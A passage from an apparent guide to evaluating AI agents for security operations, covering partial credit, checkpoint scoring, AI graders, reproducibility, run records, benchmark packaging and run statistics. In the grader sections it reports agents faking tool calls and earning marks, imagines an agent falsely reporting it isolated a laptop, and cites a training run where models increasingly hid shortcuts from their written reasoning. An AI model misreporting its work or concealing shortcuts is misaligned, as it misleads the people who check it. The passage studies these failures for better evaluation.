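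GPT-4o's run on this question also shows that a correct answer can rest on an unverified assumption. It made 15 queries, searched two sets of email logs that the written solution doesn't use, and submitted the right SID for full marks. But it never found the inbox rule. The only alert description it read was about a click on a malicious link, and it assumed that the same account was involved in both the click and the rule, which happened to be true.

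In the main results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. The newest of these models date from November 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The averages also don't show how many questions a model answered fully correctly. A model can average 0.6 by answering 60% of questions correctly and earning nothing on the rest, or by answering only a third correctly and earning 0.4 on each of the others. These would be very different agents for a SOC, so anyone who publishes an average with partial credit should also publish the share of fully correct answers.

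Some of the score reflects skill with databases rather than judgement about security. The agent isn't given a description of the tables, so it has to work out their structure. Across models, the correlation between the share of queries that worked and the average score was 0.86. Querying databases is part of an analyst's job, but an agent whose scaffold already describes the tables might do much better on the same questions.

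The results also give a rough check on the p^n model. Models averaged 0.347 on questions whose answer was one link from the starting alert. If each link were an independent step with that chance of success, they would average about 0.04 on questions with three links and almost nothing on those with seven. They actually averaged 0.249 for three links, 0.237 for five and 0.328 for seven. This isn't a clean test, since longer paths offer more chances of partial credit and only 31 questions had seven links. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of those also had an easier route missing from their graph. Still, the number of links on the designer's path is a poor measure of how hard a question is.

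### Checkpoints that count activity

Microsoft's detection-rule benchmark, CTI-REALM, uses checkpoints. Microsoft scores five stages and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$R = 0.125\,s_0 + 0.075\,s_1 + 0.10\,s_2 + 0.05\,s_3 + 0.65\,s_4$$

The stages are finding a relevant report (s₀), identifying the attacker's techniques (s₁), finding the right log tables (s₂), running queries (s₃) and producing the detection (s₄). Each score s runs from 0 to 1. The heavy weight on the last stage is sensible because only the detection is useful to a SOC, but an agent could still earn 35% of the marks with a worthless detection.

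Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, ran 26 models on 50 CTI-REALM tasks and examined the benchmark's checkpoints. The checkpoints mostly measure what an agent did or mentioned, not what it submitted. An agent gets full marks for finding the right log tables if it opens all 12 tables. It gets full marks for identifying techniques if the right identifiers appear anywhere in its output, and wrong ones do not lower the score. It passes the query stage once any two different queries have returned some data.

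Garg and colleagues then scored the submission itself, and some of the rankings changed. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the original query checkpoint on 52% of tasks and Nemotron 3 Ultra on 78%. But Terra had tested the query it finally submitted on every task, while Nemotron had done so on only 48%. A team that wanted the more careful of the two would therefore have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the original checkpoint.

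A limit on the length of a run can distort checkpoint scores further. CTI-REALM stops an agent after 70 messages, and an agent that has not submitted by then gets zero at every stage, including those it had already passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash hit this limit on 12 of the 50 tasks and scored 0.51 overall. It scored 0.62 with a limit of 250 messages, which it never reached. A limit is fair if the SOC would impose the same one. Otherwise, the designer should save checkpoint scores as the agent earns them and report unfinished runs separately.

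None of this removes the variation between runs. With generous limits, one run of GLM-5.3 Flash over the 50 tasks scored 0.743 and another scored 0.703, a difference large enough to move it from first place to third. The answer key also has problems. For 16 of its log tables, the reference query meant to find the attack returned nothing, though AI judges found traces of the attack in 9 of them. Each checkpoint needs its own correct answer, so a test with five checkpoints has about five times as many places for the key to be wrong as a test with a single answer.

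Carefully built checkpoints can show how an agent went wrong, which a single score can't. In *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives logs from an attack and must reconstruct what the attacker did, in order, citing evidence for each step. The 69 cases contain 849 steps in total. For each step, the grader records the first thing that went wrong: the agent never saw the evidence, saw it but did not use it, used only part of it, or put the step in the wrong order. The best configuration tested got 39.6% of the steps right.

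The failures differed between models. Llama 4 Scout found 72% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 34% in its reconstruction, so a better search tool would probably help it little. Larger models and those with more reasoning more often failed at putting the evidence in order. In a small comparison on 12 cases, a fuller scaffold cut the share of evidence that GLM-5.2 found but left unused from 31% to 5%, although the agent found slightly less evidence in total.

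These finer measures need to be read together. In a DiagChain test where each search could return only one record, the share of unused evidence looked excellent because the agent had found hardly any evidence. A SOC could be misled in the same way if it tracks how well an agent explains the alerts it escalates, and the agent can improve that figure by escalating fewer of them. A set of stage scores should always include one for how much of the whole job the agent did.

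### AI graders that accept a good story

Scripts can compare account names and timestamps, but they can't easily mark an incident report, so evaluators often use an AI model as the grader. This can work well for short answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark ExCyTIn-Bench because agents often ignored the required format, for instance by giving an email address when the answer key had only the user name. They checked a sample by hand, including 132 submitted answers, and found no grading mistakes. Seventy-six of those answers were wrong, so the result is consistent with a grader that passes up to about 4% of wrong answers.

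The agreement also depends on what the people and the grader both count as correct. If an agent named two IP addresses and one was right, the team accepted the answer, because security experts found it helpful to narrow the search to two addresses. This rule is reasonable when an analyst will check both, but it would be a bad one for an agent that blocks addresses itself, since the agent would also block a harmless address.

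*CT0* (2026) avoids the question by scoring answers to 84 ExCyTIn-Bench questions with exact matching and no AI grader. It also checks whether each correct answer by its own model appears in the results of a query that the model ran, and every one does. The GPT-4o run on the inbox rule would have passed this check too, which rules out answers with no support in the retrieved data but, as the paper says, doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

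Long, open-ended tasks are harder to grade. OmniStepBench has 233 tasks, and an AI model marked some or all of the work in 4,096 of its runs. Liu and colleagues found 143 runs in which this grader had awarded marks that the record didn't support:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent went round in circles until it ran out of room, and still got marks | 86 |
| The grader took the model answer in its own marking instructions for the agent's work | 26 |
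| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but no tool ran | 20 |
| The agent's output was incomplete or garbled | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time, and still got marks | 4 |

In one of these runs, the agent had to save an answer to a file. It wrote text that looked like a command to save the right answer but never created the file, and the grader gave it full marks. In another, the agent reported that a table contained no anomalies, but the grader praised it for finding the two listed in the marking instructions. Both grading errors could happen without the agent trying to fool the grader, which is a separate problem.

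The security equivalent would be an agent that reports "I have isolated the laptop" even though its request to the EDR system failed. A grader that reads only the report might well mark the task as passed while the laptop is still on the network.

The 143 cases make up 3.5% of the runs that an AI model marked, and 124 of them came from smaller models running on a single machine with limited memory for text. The rate would probably be lower with the strongest commercial models. However, the search covered only suspiciously generous marks, not good work that the grader had failed, so the total number of errors is likely to be higher. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies, by You and colleagues and by Gurram, in which graders inferred success from plausible output without checking that anything had happened. They also cite a finding from Claw-Eval, another agent benchmark, that graders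 without audit logs missed a substantial number of problems.

Their remedy is to check the evidence behind the marks. Simple rules flag any run that earned marks but shows few signs of real work, such as one with no tool calls or no saved file. A second AI model, from a different developer, then reads the flagged run's full trajectory and files, and cancels the marks if nothing supports them. The rules flagged 182 runs, and the second model cancelled the marks in 143 of them. On 100 runs that human experts also marked, the average gap between the AI's marks and the experts' fell from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

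That halving probably overstates the benefit. The check changed 143 of 4,096 scores, and no score can change by more than 1, so the average gap over all these runs can't have fallen by more than 0.035. The 100 runs must have had a higher proportion of cancelled marks than the full set. The check is still worth having, because it takes little to run and removes the dangerous errors.

In security tests, evaluators can often replace the AI judge with a direct check. If the agent reports that it isolated a laptop, the harness can check this in the EDR system. If the agent reports that it fixed a flaw, the harness can run the attack again and then test that the service still works. These checks give the same answer each time, whereas AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same work. Garg and colleagues had three AI judges assess the techniques named in each detection rule three times.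 Each judge gave the same verdict all three times for only 89% to 93% of the techniques. Evaluators can't always reduce this variation by setting the temperature to zero, because some current models no longer accept that setting. Garg and colleagues averaged all nine verdicts, which is a sensible minimum for important scores.

### When there is more than one right route

Partial credit and checkpoints both rely on the designer knowing how a good investigator would proceed, but real cases can usually be solved in several ways. In the laptop case, one agent might find the second laptop by searching network logs for the unfamiliar address, and another by searching every machine for the downloaded file. If the key gives a mark for "searched the network logs", the second agent loses that mark even though it also found the laptop.

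Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, have the same difficulty. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, propose a way round it in *From Controlled to the Wild*. Experts list the weaknesses in the target, and the grader checks which of them the agent reported, without scoring the route it took.

Each entry in the list needs the right amount of detail. If an entry is only "injection flaw", the grader can't tell which of several flaws the agent has found. If it describes one way of exploiting the flaw, the grader will reject an agent that proved the flaw in another way. An AI model then compares each of the agent's findings with the whole list and may link it to several entries. Finally, an algorithm matches as many findings to entries as possible, using each finding and each entry at most once.

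Suppose the list has two flaws, one in the login page and one in the search page. The agent reports three findings. Two describe the login flaw in different words, and the third is a vague claim that a page is open to injection, which could mean either flaw. The AI model links the first two findings to the login flaw and the third to both flaws. The algorithm then pairs one of the login findings with the login flaw and the vague finding with the search flaw. The agent gets credit for two flaws, and the other login finding is a duplicate.

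Pairing prevents an agent from earning marks twice for the same discovery. It also makes it easier for vague reports to earn marks, because every doubt is resolved in the agent's favour. In the example, the agent may never have looked at the search page. A stricter test could require each finding to name the page and include a request that triggers the flaw, and the harness could then send the request.

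The same method suits defensive investigations, with compromised machines and accounts in place of flaws. It works less well when the steps themselves matter. A SOC may need its agent to copy a laptop's memory before switching the laptop off, or to get approval before isolating a server. The evaluator should check such requirements as separate pass-or-fail conditions instead of including them in a general mark for method.

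No expert list is complete. An agent may report a real weakness that the experts missed, and the grader will count it as a false alarm. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review findings that match nothing on the list, add the real ones and rescore earlier runs. This makes the list more accurate over time, but a score is then meaningful only alongside the version of the list used, and two organisations that update their lists separately will soon be running different tests.

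### What the agent writes about its own work

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. This text is useful for finding out why a run failed, but it is weak evidence of what the agent did. In GPT-4o's run on the inbox rule, the agent wrote that it would look for tables about email and inbox rules, but it queried the sign-in log next. A grader that gave marks for the stated plan would have credited a search the agent had not made.

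Models' written reasoning is often unavailable. Of the seven closed models that Garg and colleagues tested, four returned their reasoning in encrypted form, two returned none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without a reasoning stage. Any score that draws on written reasoning therefore treats models differently according to what their makers disclose. This may partly explain why the three GPT-5.6 models, whose reasoning is encrypted, scored between 0.23 and 0.36 higher on identifying techniques when Garg and colleagues marked the submitted rule instead of searching all the visible text. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 returned no readable reasoning either and its score hardly changed.

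Scoring a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative if developers train on the scores. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Evaluators should base marks on tool calls, their results and the final state of the machines, all of which the harness can record without relying on the agent's description. They can still use the agent's written reasoning to help find where a run went wrong. If the agent writes that it checked a user's sign-in records but the harness recorded no such query, the agent did not check them.

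## Recording and packaging a run so that others can repeat it

The harness's log of tool calls shows what an agent did. To repeat the test, another team also needs to know which model and surrounding software the agent used, how much memory the machines had, and which version of the answer key the grader used. Changing any of these can shift a score by more than the gap between two competing products.

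### Why the same agent gets different scores

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random. Evaluators can fix the seed (the number that starts the random draw) if the provider allows it, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most likely token. Runs still diverge because, as described earlier, the probabilities differ slightly each time.

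The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

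Such small errors can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. In two answers to the same question, the model's top choice was "know" in the first (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in the second (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"), and the answers differed from that word on.

On a hosted model, the order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests. The server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch each time. Servers also store intermediate results for text they have already processed, which saves a lot of computation with agents because each turn resends the history so far. *Same Request,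 Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing these results changes outputs in multi-turn agent runs, and that the runs repeated token for token with reuse switched off.

The effect on scores depends on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 9.15 percentage points, or just under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The spread on AIME'24 disappeared when the model ran in FP32, a 32-bit format.

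Evaluators who run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can now remove this variation with little slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs in September 2025, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) made outputs independent of the batch while taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server. Existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. A SOC that rents its model over the internet usually can't choose how the provider runs it.

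Exact repetition is useful for debugging and audits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide whether they need identical text or stable task performance. Comparing agents requires only stable performance. An exact replay shows only one of the routes the agent could have taken, so it can't replace an average over many runs.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out that two papers written six months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models. Evaluators should request a dated version of the model where one exists, and always record the dates of the runs. This may not be enough, since the GPT-5.6 scores described earlier fell while the model names stayed the same.

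A provider's filters can stop a request before the model sees it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a test scoring only the answers will record such a block as a failure by the model. This seems especially likely in security tests, because attack logs contain many malicious commands.

Scaffolds change often, and small changes can matter. One example, from Zhu and colleagues, is how a scaffold shortens the history when it exceeds the model's input limit. If the scaffold drops a search result that named a second laptop, the agent may never report that laptop. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite after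 an afternoon of reading.

### Machines, the outside world and graders

Most agent tests run in containers, which are isolated packages of programs and files that behave like small machines. Each container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system kills it if it exceeds that limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much these settings matter by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks.

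Infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of runs to fail when the hard resource limit equalled the recommended allocation, 2.1% when it was three times the recommendation, and 0.5% when there was no limit. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommendation changed the score by no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents began solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented, and with no limit the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest one. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

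The same could happen in a log investigation. An agent that loads every log record into memory would crash under a tight memory limit, while one that filters records inside the database would be unaffected. Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and choosing them so that agents score about the same at either. It also suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It tested mainly its own models, but the mechanism is not specific to them.

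Time limits can also affect results, because an agent gets fewer turns if the provider's service is slow at busy hours. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 82 hard tasks in two scaffolds each, and 453 of the 1,476 runs timed out with no answer. Limiting turns instead of time keeps a slow service from reducing the number of turns an agent gets.

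Changes in live web content can make a task easier or harder over time. Suppose the agent looks up the unfamiliar address from the infected laptop in a threat intelligence service. The service has no record of the address on the day of the attack, but a month later it lists the address as malicious, and the agent needs much less skill to reach the right verdict. Evaluators should save the service's original replies and serve those to every agent. Zhu and colleagues draw the same distinction between BrowseComp, a test of web research that depends on live search, and BrowseComp-Plus, which provides a fixed collection of documents.

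Finally, evaluators correct their tests. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty graders, instructions and environments. Fixing these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what users must redo after the benchmark is corrected, and other benchmarks could copy this system. A change in the first part of the number means users must run their agents again. A change in the second means they only need to regrade saved runs, and a change in the third means old scores still stand. Version 4.0 got a new first number because the maintainers changed the machines' resources and removed eight tasks.

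### What published benchmarks leave out

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much of this information well-known benchmark papers provide. They read eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, along with the public code for each. They scored each paper 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on five fields, and averaged the scores for the fields that applied.

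| Field | What the paper should state | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, which tasks, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, serving software, sampling, seed, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
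| Failure breakdown | How many runs failed in each way | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the model, and none identified a fixed container image. SWE-bench, probably the most widely used of the eight, scored 0.20. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counted five types of outcome in every environment.

The harness field, which static benchmarks don't have, slightly raises the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that it has the opposite effect. Without that field, the average would fall to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also scored cost inconsistently. The paper for MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got none. Agent papers still score lower than static benchmarks when the cost field is left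 out, averaging 0.47 against 0.71.

A single auditor scored each paper once, and the two researchers acknowledge that another person could reasonably change two or three scores. For two papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository. The twelve papers are not a random sample. They all introduced benchmarks, none for cyber defence, and the audit did not cover the many later papers that report scores on those benchmarks. The audit is good evidence that careful and influential teams omit important settings, but weak evidence of how often the whole field does so.

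Every zero in the audit reflected an omission from the paper, not a false statement. This suggests that people mostly forget these details rather than hide them, and that the harness should record them automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches that do this for two open-source agent tools, in about 30 lines of code each.

### A complete run record

The record below is for an invented agent that investigates intrusions such as the case of the two laptops. It extends Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template with the settings that mattered in the measurements above. All names and values are made up, and the long codes are shortened.

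| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026, with runs spread over day and night |
| Decision | Which of two agents should investigate alerts, with an analyst checking each report |
| Subject of the comparison | The complete agent, meaning the model and its scaffold |
| Benchmark | Laptop Intrusions 2.1.0, code version 7c41e9a, all 20 tasks |
| Data | 412,000 log records, checksum sha256:5be0…; clock in the environment set to 3 March 2026, 09:00 |
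| Model | example-model-2026-09-30, through the provider's own service, on a standard account |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, at most 16,000 output tokens per turn; provider offers no seed |
| Serving | Chips, number format and batching unknown; reuse of stored work switched on |
| Scaffold | log-investigator 1.4.2, code version b09d3f1, system prompt checksum sha256:e77a… |
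| History and retries | Scaffold summarises the oldest results after 150,000 tokens and retries a failed tool call twice |
| Tools | SQL log search (at most 200 rows per reply), machine lookup, report submission |
| Stopping rule | 40 turns or 60 minutes, whichever comes first |
| Environment image | log-lab@sha256:9f2c… |
| Resources | 2 processors; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, container killed at 12 GB |
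| Network | No internet; saved threat intelligence replies from 3 March 2026 |
| Harness | example-harness 0.9.3 |
| Grader | Script 2.1.0, code version 7c41e9a; passes a run only if it lists every affected machine and account and no others |
| Runs | 5 per task, 100 in total |
| Result | 58 of 100 runs passed |
| Failures | 28 wrong or incomplete reports, 9 at the turn limit, 3 at the time limit, 2 refusals |
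| Repeated runs | 4 runs in which the log database failed to start, repeated with the same settings |
| Cost | 61.0 million input and 1.9 million output tokens, 2,310 tool calls, 31 machine-hours; $211.50 at $3 and $15 per million tokens |
| Saved files | All trajectories, reports and grader results, with checksums |

The entry for serving lists most of the details as unknown, which is better than leaving it out because other teams can then see that they can't expect identical text. A team that runs its own model can fill in this entry. *Inference for Reasoning Models* lists what an exact replay requires: the versions of the model and its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the serving software, the method it uses to compute attention, the number format, the state of the cache, and the batching rule.

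The entry for repeated runs matters because reruns are easy to abuse. If a team reruns only the failures it finds suspicious, its score will go up. Teams should set the rule for repeating a run before the test starts, and the rule should cover only faults unrelated to the agent. A container that ran out of memory is a hard case because the agent may have caused the fault.

A complete record can still describe a bad test. Software can check that every entry is present, but not that the values make sense. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checker would accept a sampling temperature of 999.

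### Why a digest fixes an image and a tag does not

A container starts from an image, a saved copy of all its files. Teams usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as log-lab:latest or log-lab:2.1. The image's owner can move a tag to a different image at any time. If the owner moves the tag to a new version with a different log search tool, the command that fetched the old image will now fetch the new one, with no warning.

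A digest is a long code that software calculates from the contents of the image. Changing even one byte of the image changes the digest. When a team requests `log-lab@sha256:9f2c…`, its software can check that the image it receives matches the digest and reject it if it doesn't. For this reason, Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave full credit only for a digest.

Publishing the build instructions isn't enough, because they may download the current version of some program. Two teams that follow them a year apart can then get different images. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, provides instructions but no finished image with a digest. Even a digest doesn't control what a container downloads after it starts, and it's useless if nobody has kept a copy of the image.

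### Packaging the parts separately

A benchmark is much easier to share if the task, the environment, the agent and the grader are separate parts with fixed interfaces between them. Another team can then test its own agent without touching the grader, or correct the grader without rebuilding the environment. Shared interfaces also save work. Shi and colleagues point out that connecting every agent to every benchmark by hand takes one integration for each pair, or 1,760 integrations for 80 benchmarks and 22 agents. Connecting each benchmark and each agent once to a shared format takes only 102.

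The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is a free add-on to Inspect for building cyber evaluations in this way. A designer writes two configuration files. For the two-laptop case, the evaluation file would hold the alert and the instructions, and the infrastructure file would describe the machines and the log database. The designer can then define variants, such as one in which the agent gets the alert and one in which it must find the intrusion without it. Before any agent runs, the designer checks that the task is solvable. Inspect supplies the agent, its connection to the model, the isolated machines and the scoring.

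The institute used Inspect Cyber for several months before releasing it, on tasks ranging from simple hacking challenges to simulated company networks. It describes the tool as robust but gives no figures on how closely different teams' results agree. The format makes tests easier to share, but two teams still need to use the same settings for their scores to match.

Harbor, an open-source harness that grew out of Terminal-Bench, puts each task in a folder of its own. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* lists the files that every folder must contain:

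| File | What it would hold in the two-laptop case |
|---|---|
| instruction.md | The alert, and the order to report every affected machine and account |
| task.toml | The task's name, time limits, processors, memory and storage |
| environment/Dockerfile | Instructions for building the container with the logs and search tool |
| solution/solve.sh | A script that carries out a correct investigation |
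| tests/test.sh | The grader, which writes a score from 0 to 1 to a set file |

The user chooses the agent separately, so the folder does not include it. Harbor builds the container, connects the agent, and lets it work until it finishes or runs out of time. It then runs the grader and saves the score, the trajectory and the token counts. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the layout also prevents a common mistake in the older format, in which designers copied the tests into the image where the agent could read them.

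Harbor's examples do not follow all the advice above. Its sample build instructions start from python:3.13-slim, a tag rather than a digest, and install another program without naming a version. The sample settings give one figure for memory, although Anthropic recommends two. A team that uses Harbor should build each image once, store it and record its digest.

### Checking that a converted benchmark is still the same test

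Converting a benchmark to a new format can change it by accident. A different prompt, time limit or base image can shift the score by several points. Harbor therefore requires evidence that the original and the converted version measure the same thing, which it calls parity. The guide sets out the procedure:

1. Run the reference solution to every task through the converted version. Each one should get full marks.
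2. Match the two sides exactly, including the agent's version, the dated model name, the prompts, the tools and the limits.
3. Run the same agent on 5 to 10 tasks on both sides and fix any faults.
4. Do one full run on each side, then continue until each side has three.
5. Compare the scores. The two sides match if their ranges overlap, which means that neither side's lowest score is above the other side's highest.

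If the ranges don't overlap, the guide tells people to rule out crashes first, then read the trajectories, then compare which tasks each side solved. If each side solved a similar number of tasks that the other didn't, chance is a likely explanation. If nearly all the differences favour one side, the conversion is probably at fault.

The first step, running the reference solutions, is useful even to teams that never convert anything. When Shi and colleagues ran the reference solutions for SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, 15 were invalid and 9 ran out of time. The scoring script for DA-Code, a data analysis benchmark, needed 11 corrections before the reference answers got full marks. A SOC can run the same check with a known solution to each of its own tasks.

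The overlap rule is much weaker. Suppose the original scores 40, 44 and 48 in its three runs, and the converted version scores 47, 50 and 53. The ranges overlap, so the conversion passes, even though its average is 6 points higher. The rule can also fail a perfect conversion. If the two versions are identical and scores never tie, there is a 10% chance that the ranges from three runs of each won't overlap. With five runs of each, the chance falls to 0.8%, but a faulty conversion also becomes more likely to pass, because extra runs can only widen the ranges. More runs should instead make a faulty conversion easier to catch. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough runs to rule out anything bigger.

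Checks on expensive benchmarks often cover few tasks. CyberGym, the vulnerability benchmark described earlier, has 1,507 tasks, but the comparison between its original and converted versions covered only 10. The team also checked the reference solutions for only those 10 tasks, because the images that hold the full set take up about 10 terabytes. With 10 tasks, one extra success moves the score by 10 percentage points. The comparison also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively weak model that might never reach the parts of a task where a fault would show. Scores on the converted version are therefore useful for comparing agents on that version, but they are not interchangeable with scores on the original.

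### What packaging cannot preserve

A package can contain everything except a model that its provider keeps on its own servers. Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, however good the record is. Shi and colleagues tested two Gemini models in April 2026 under "preview" names, which did not refer to fixed versions, so they could record only the names and dates. A security product that runs in its vendor's cloud and updates itself presents the same problem.

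Saved trajectories are the best substitute for rerunning an agent once its model is no longer available. Shi and colleagues published 793,698 runs, about 340 gigabytes compressed, with a checksum for each. Other people can use these runs to check the grading and apply a corrected answer key. In a log investigation, for example, if someone finds a machine missing from the key, a team could rescore every old run from the saved reports. Rescoring works only if the fault was in the grader. If the instructions or the logs were wrong, the agent might have acted differently on a corrected task.

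Evaluators can also include an open-weight model in every round of tests and keep a copy of its weights and serving software. If its score on the same package changes from one year to the next, something other than the model has changed. If its score stays the same while a hosted model's score drops, the cause is more likely on the provider's side. This costs relatively little and gives later teams at least one result they can repeat in full.

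### Whether every model should use the same scaffold

A fixed scaffold makes it possible to say that one model did better than another, because nothing else differed. But it may also hold some models back. Developers often train a model to work with particular tools, and then build a scaffold around its habits. Shi and colleagues tested each model in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that works with models from any company, and in a second, more elaborate one:

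| Model | Second scaffold | Tasks solved in it | Tasks solved in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (OpenAI) | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI (Google) | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 6.1% | 8.5% |

The three models that ran in their own makers' scaffolds all did better there than in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold. GLM and Kimi, which ran in another company's scaffold, did slightly worse there than in Terminus-2. The ranking is the same in both cases, but GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by six tasks in the makers' scaffolds and by three in Terminus-2. Each combination of model and scaffold ran the 82 tasks only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Terminus-2 lacks built-in web and image tools, which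 explains part of the gap between it and the makers' scaffolds.

In a larger study of eight models on 54 benchmarks, the same team found that the choice of model mattered 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold. This seems to be only weak support for using one scaffold for everything, because the eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, and were bound to differ widely. The scaffold matters relatively more to a buyer choosing among the best few models, which differ much less. An average over 54 benchmarks can also hide large effects on individual ones, such as the 29-point gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found for Devstral-2.

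Zhu and colleagues argue that the dispute comes from treating agent performance as a single quantity. A test with a fixed scaffold shows which model works better in that scaffold, while a test in which competitors bring their own scaffolds shows which complete system works better. A third kind of test deliberately varies the conditions, for example by using several scaffolds, to find out whether a result holds up. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to declare in advance which kind of test they are running and to rank the results of each kind separately.

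The distinction in this position paper resolves most of the disagreement, although it doesn't settle which test a particular buyer needs. A SOC buying a finished product should test the whole product, because it will never use the model without the vendor's scaffold. It should still give every product the same logs, time and budget. A team building its own agent should hold its scaffold constant while it compares models, then adapt the scaffold to the best two or three and test again. Without the second round, it could reject a model that would have won with a few changes to the prompts.

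A fixed scaffold can also favour some models over others, even if everyone uses it. If its developers worked with one company's model, its prompts and tool formats probably suit that model best. Evaluators can check this by running a few tasks in a second scaffold and seeing whether the models' ranking changes. When they publish, they should name the scaffold beside the model, as the research group Epoch AI does for its Terminal-Bench results.

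## Deciding how many runs are enough

In the invented run record above, the agent passed 58 of 100 runs, with five runs at each of 20 tasks. If the team repeated the test with the same agent and tasks, it might well get 54 or 62 passes. If it also swapped the tasks for 20 others of the same kind, it might get 48 or 70. Running each task more times reduces the chance variation within tasks, but the team would have to add tasks to reduce the variation that comes from which ones it chose. A team therefore needs a rough estimate of both kinds of variation before it decides how to spend its budget.

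### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

An agent's success rate on a task is the share of runs it would pass if the team could keep running it indefinitely. B is the variance of this rate across tasks, and it is large when the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always passes or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent passes half the time.

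With n tasks and k runs of each, the standard error (SE), or typical gap between the measured average and the true one, follows from

$$SE^2 = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this reasoning for language models, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

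The example agent has an average success rate of 0.60, B = 0.10 and W = 0.14. The two variances always add up to the average times one minus the average, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The last column of the table shows the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a range that should contain the true average about 95% of the time.

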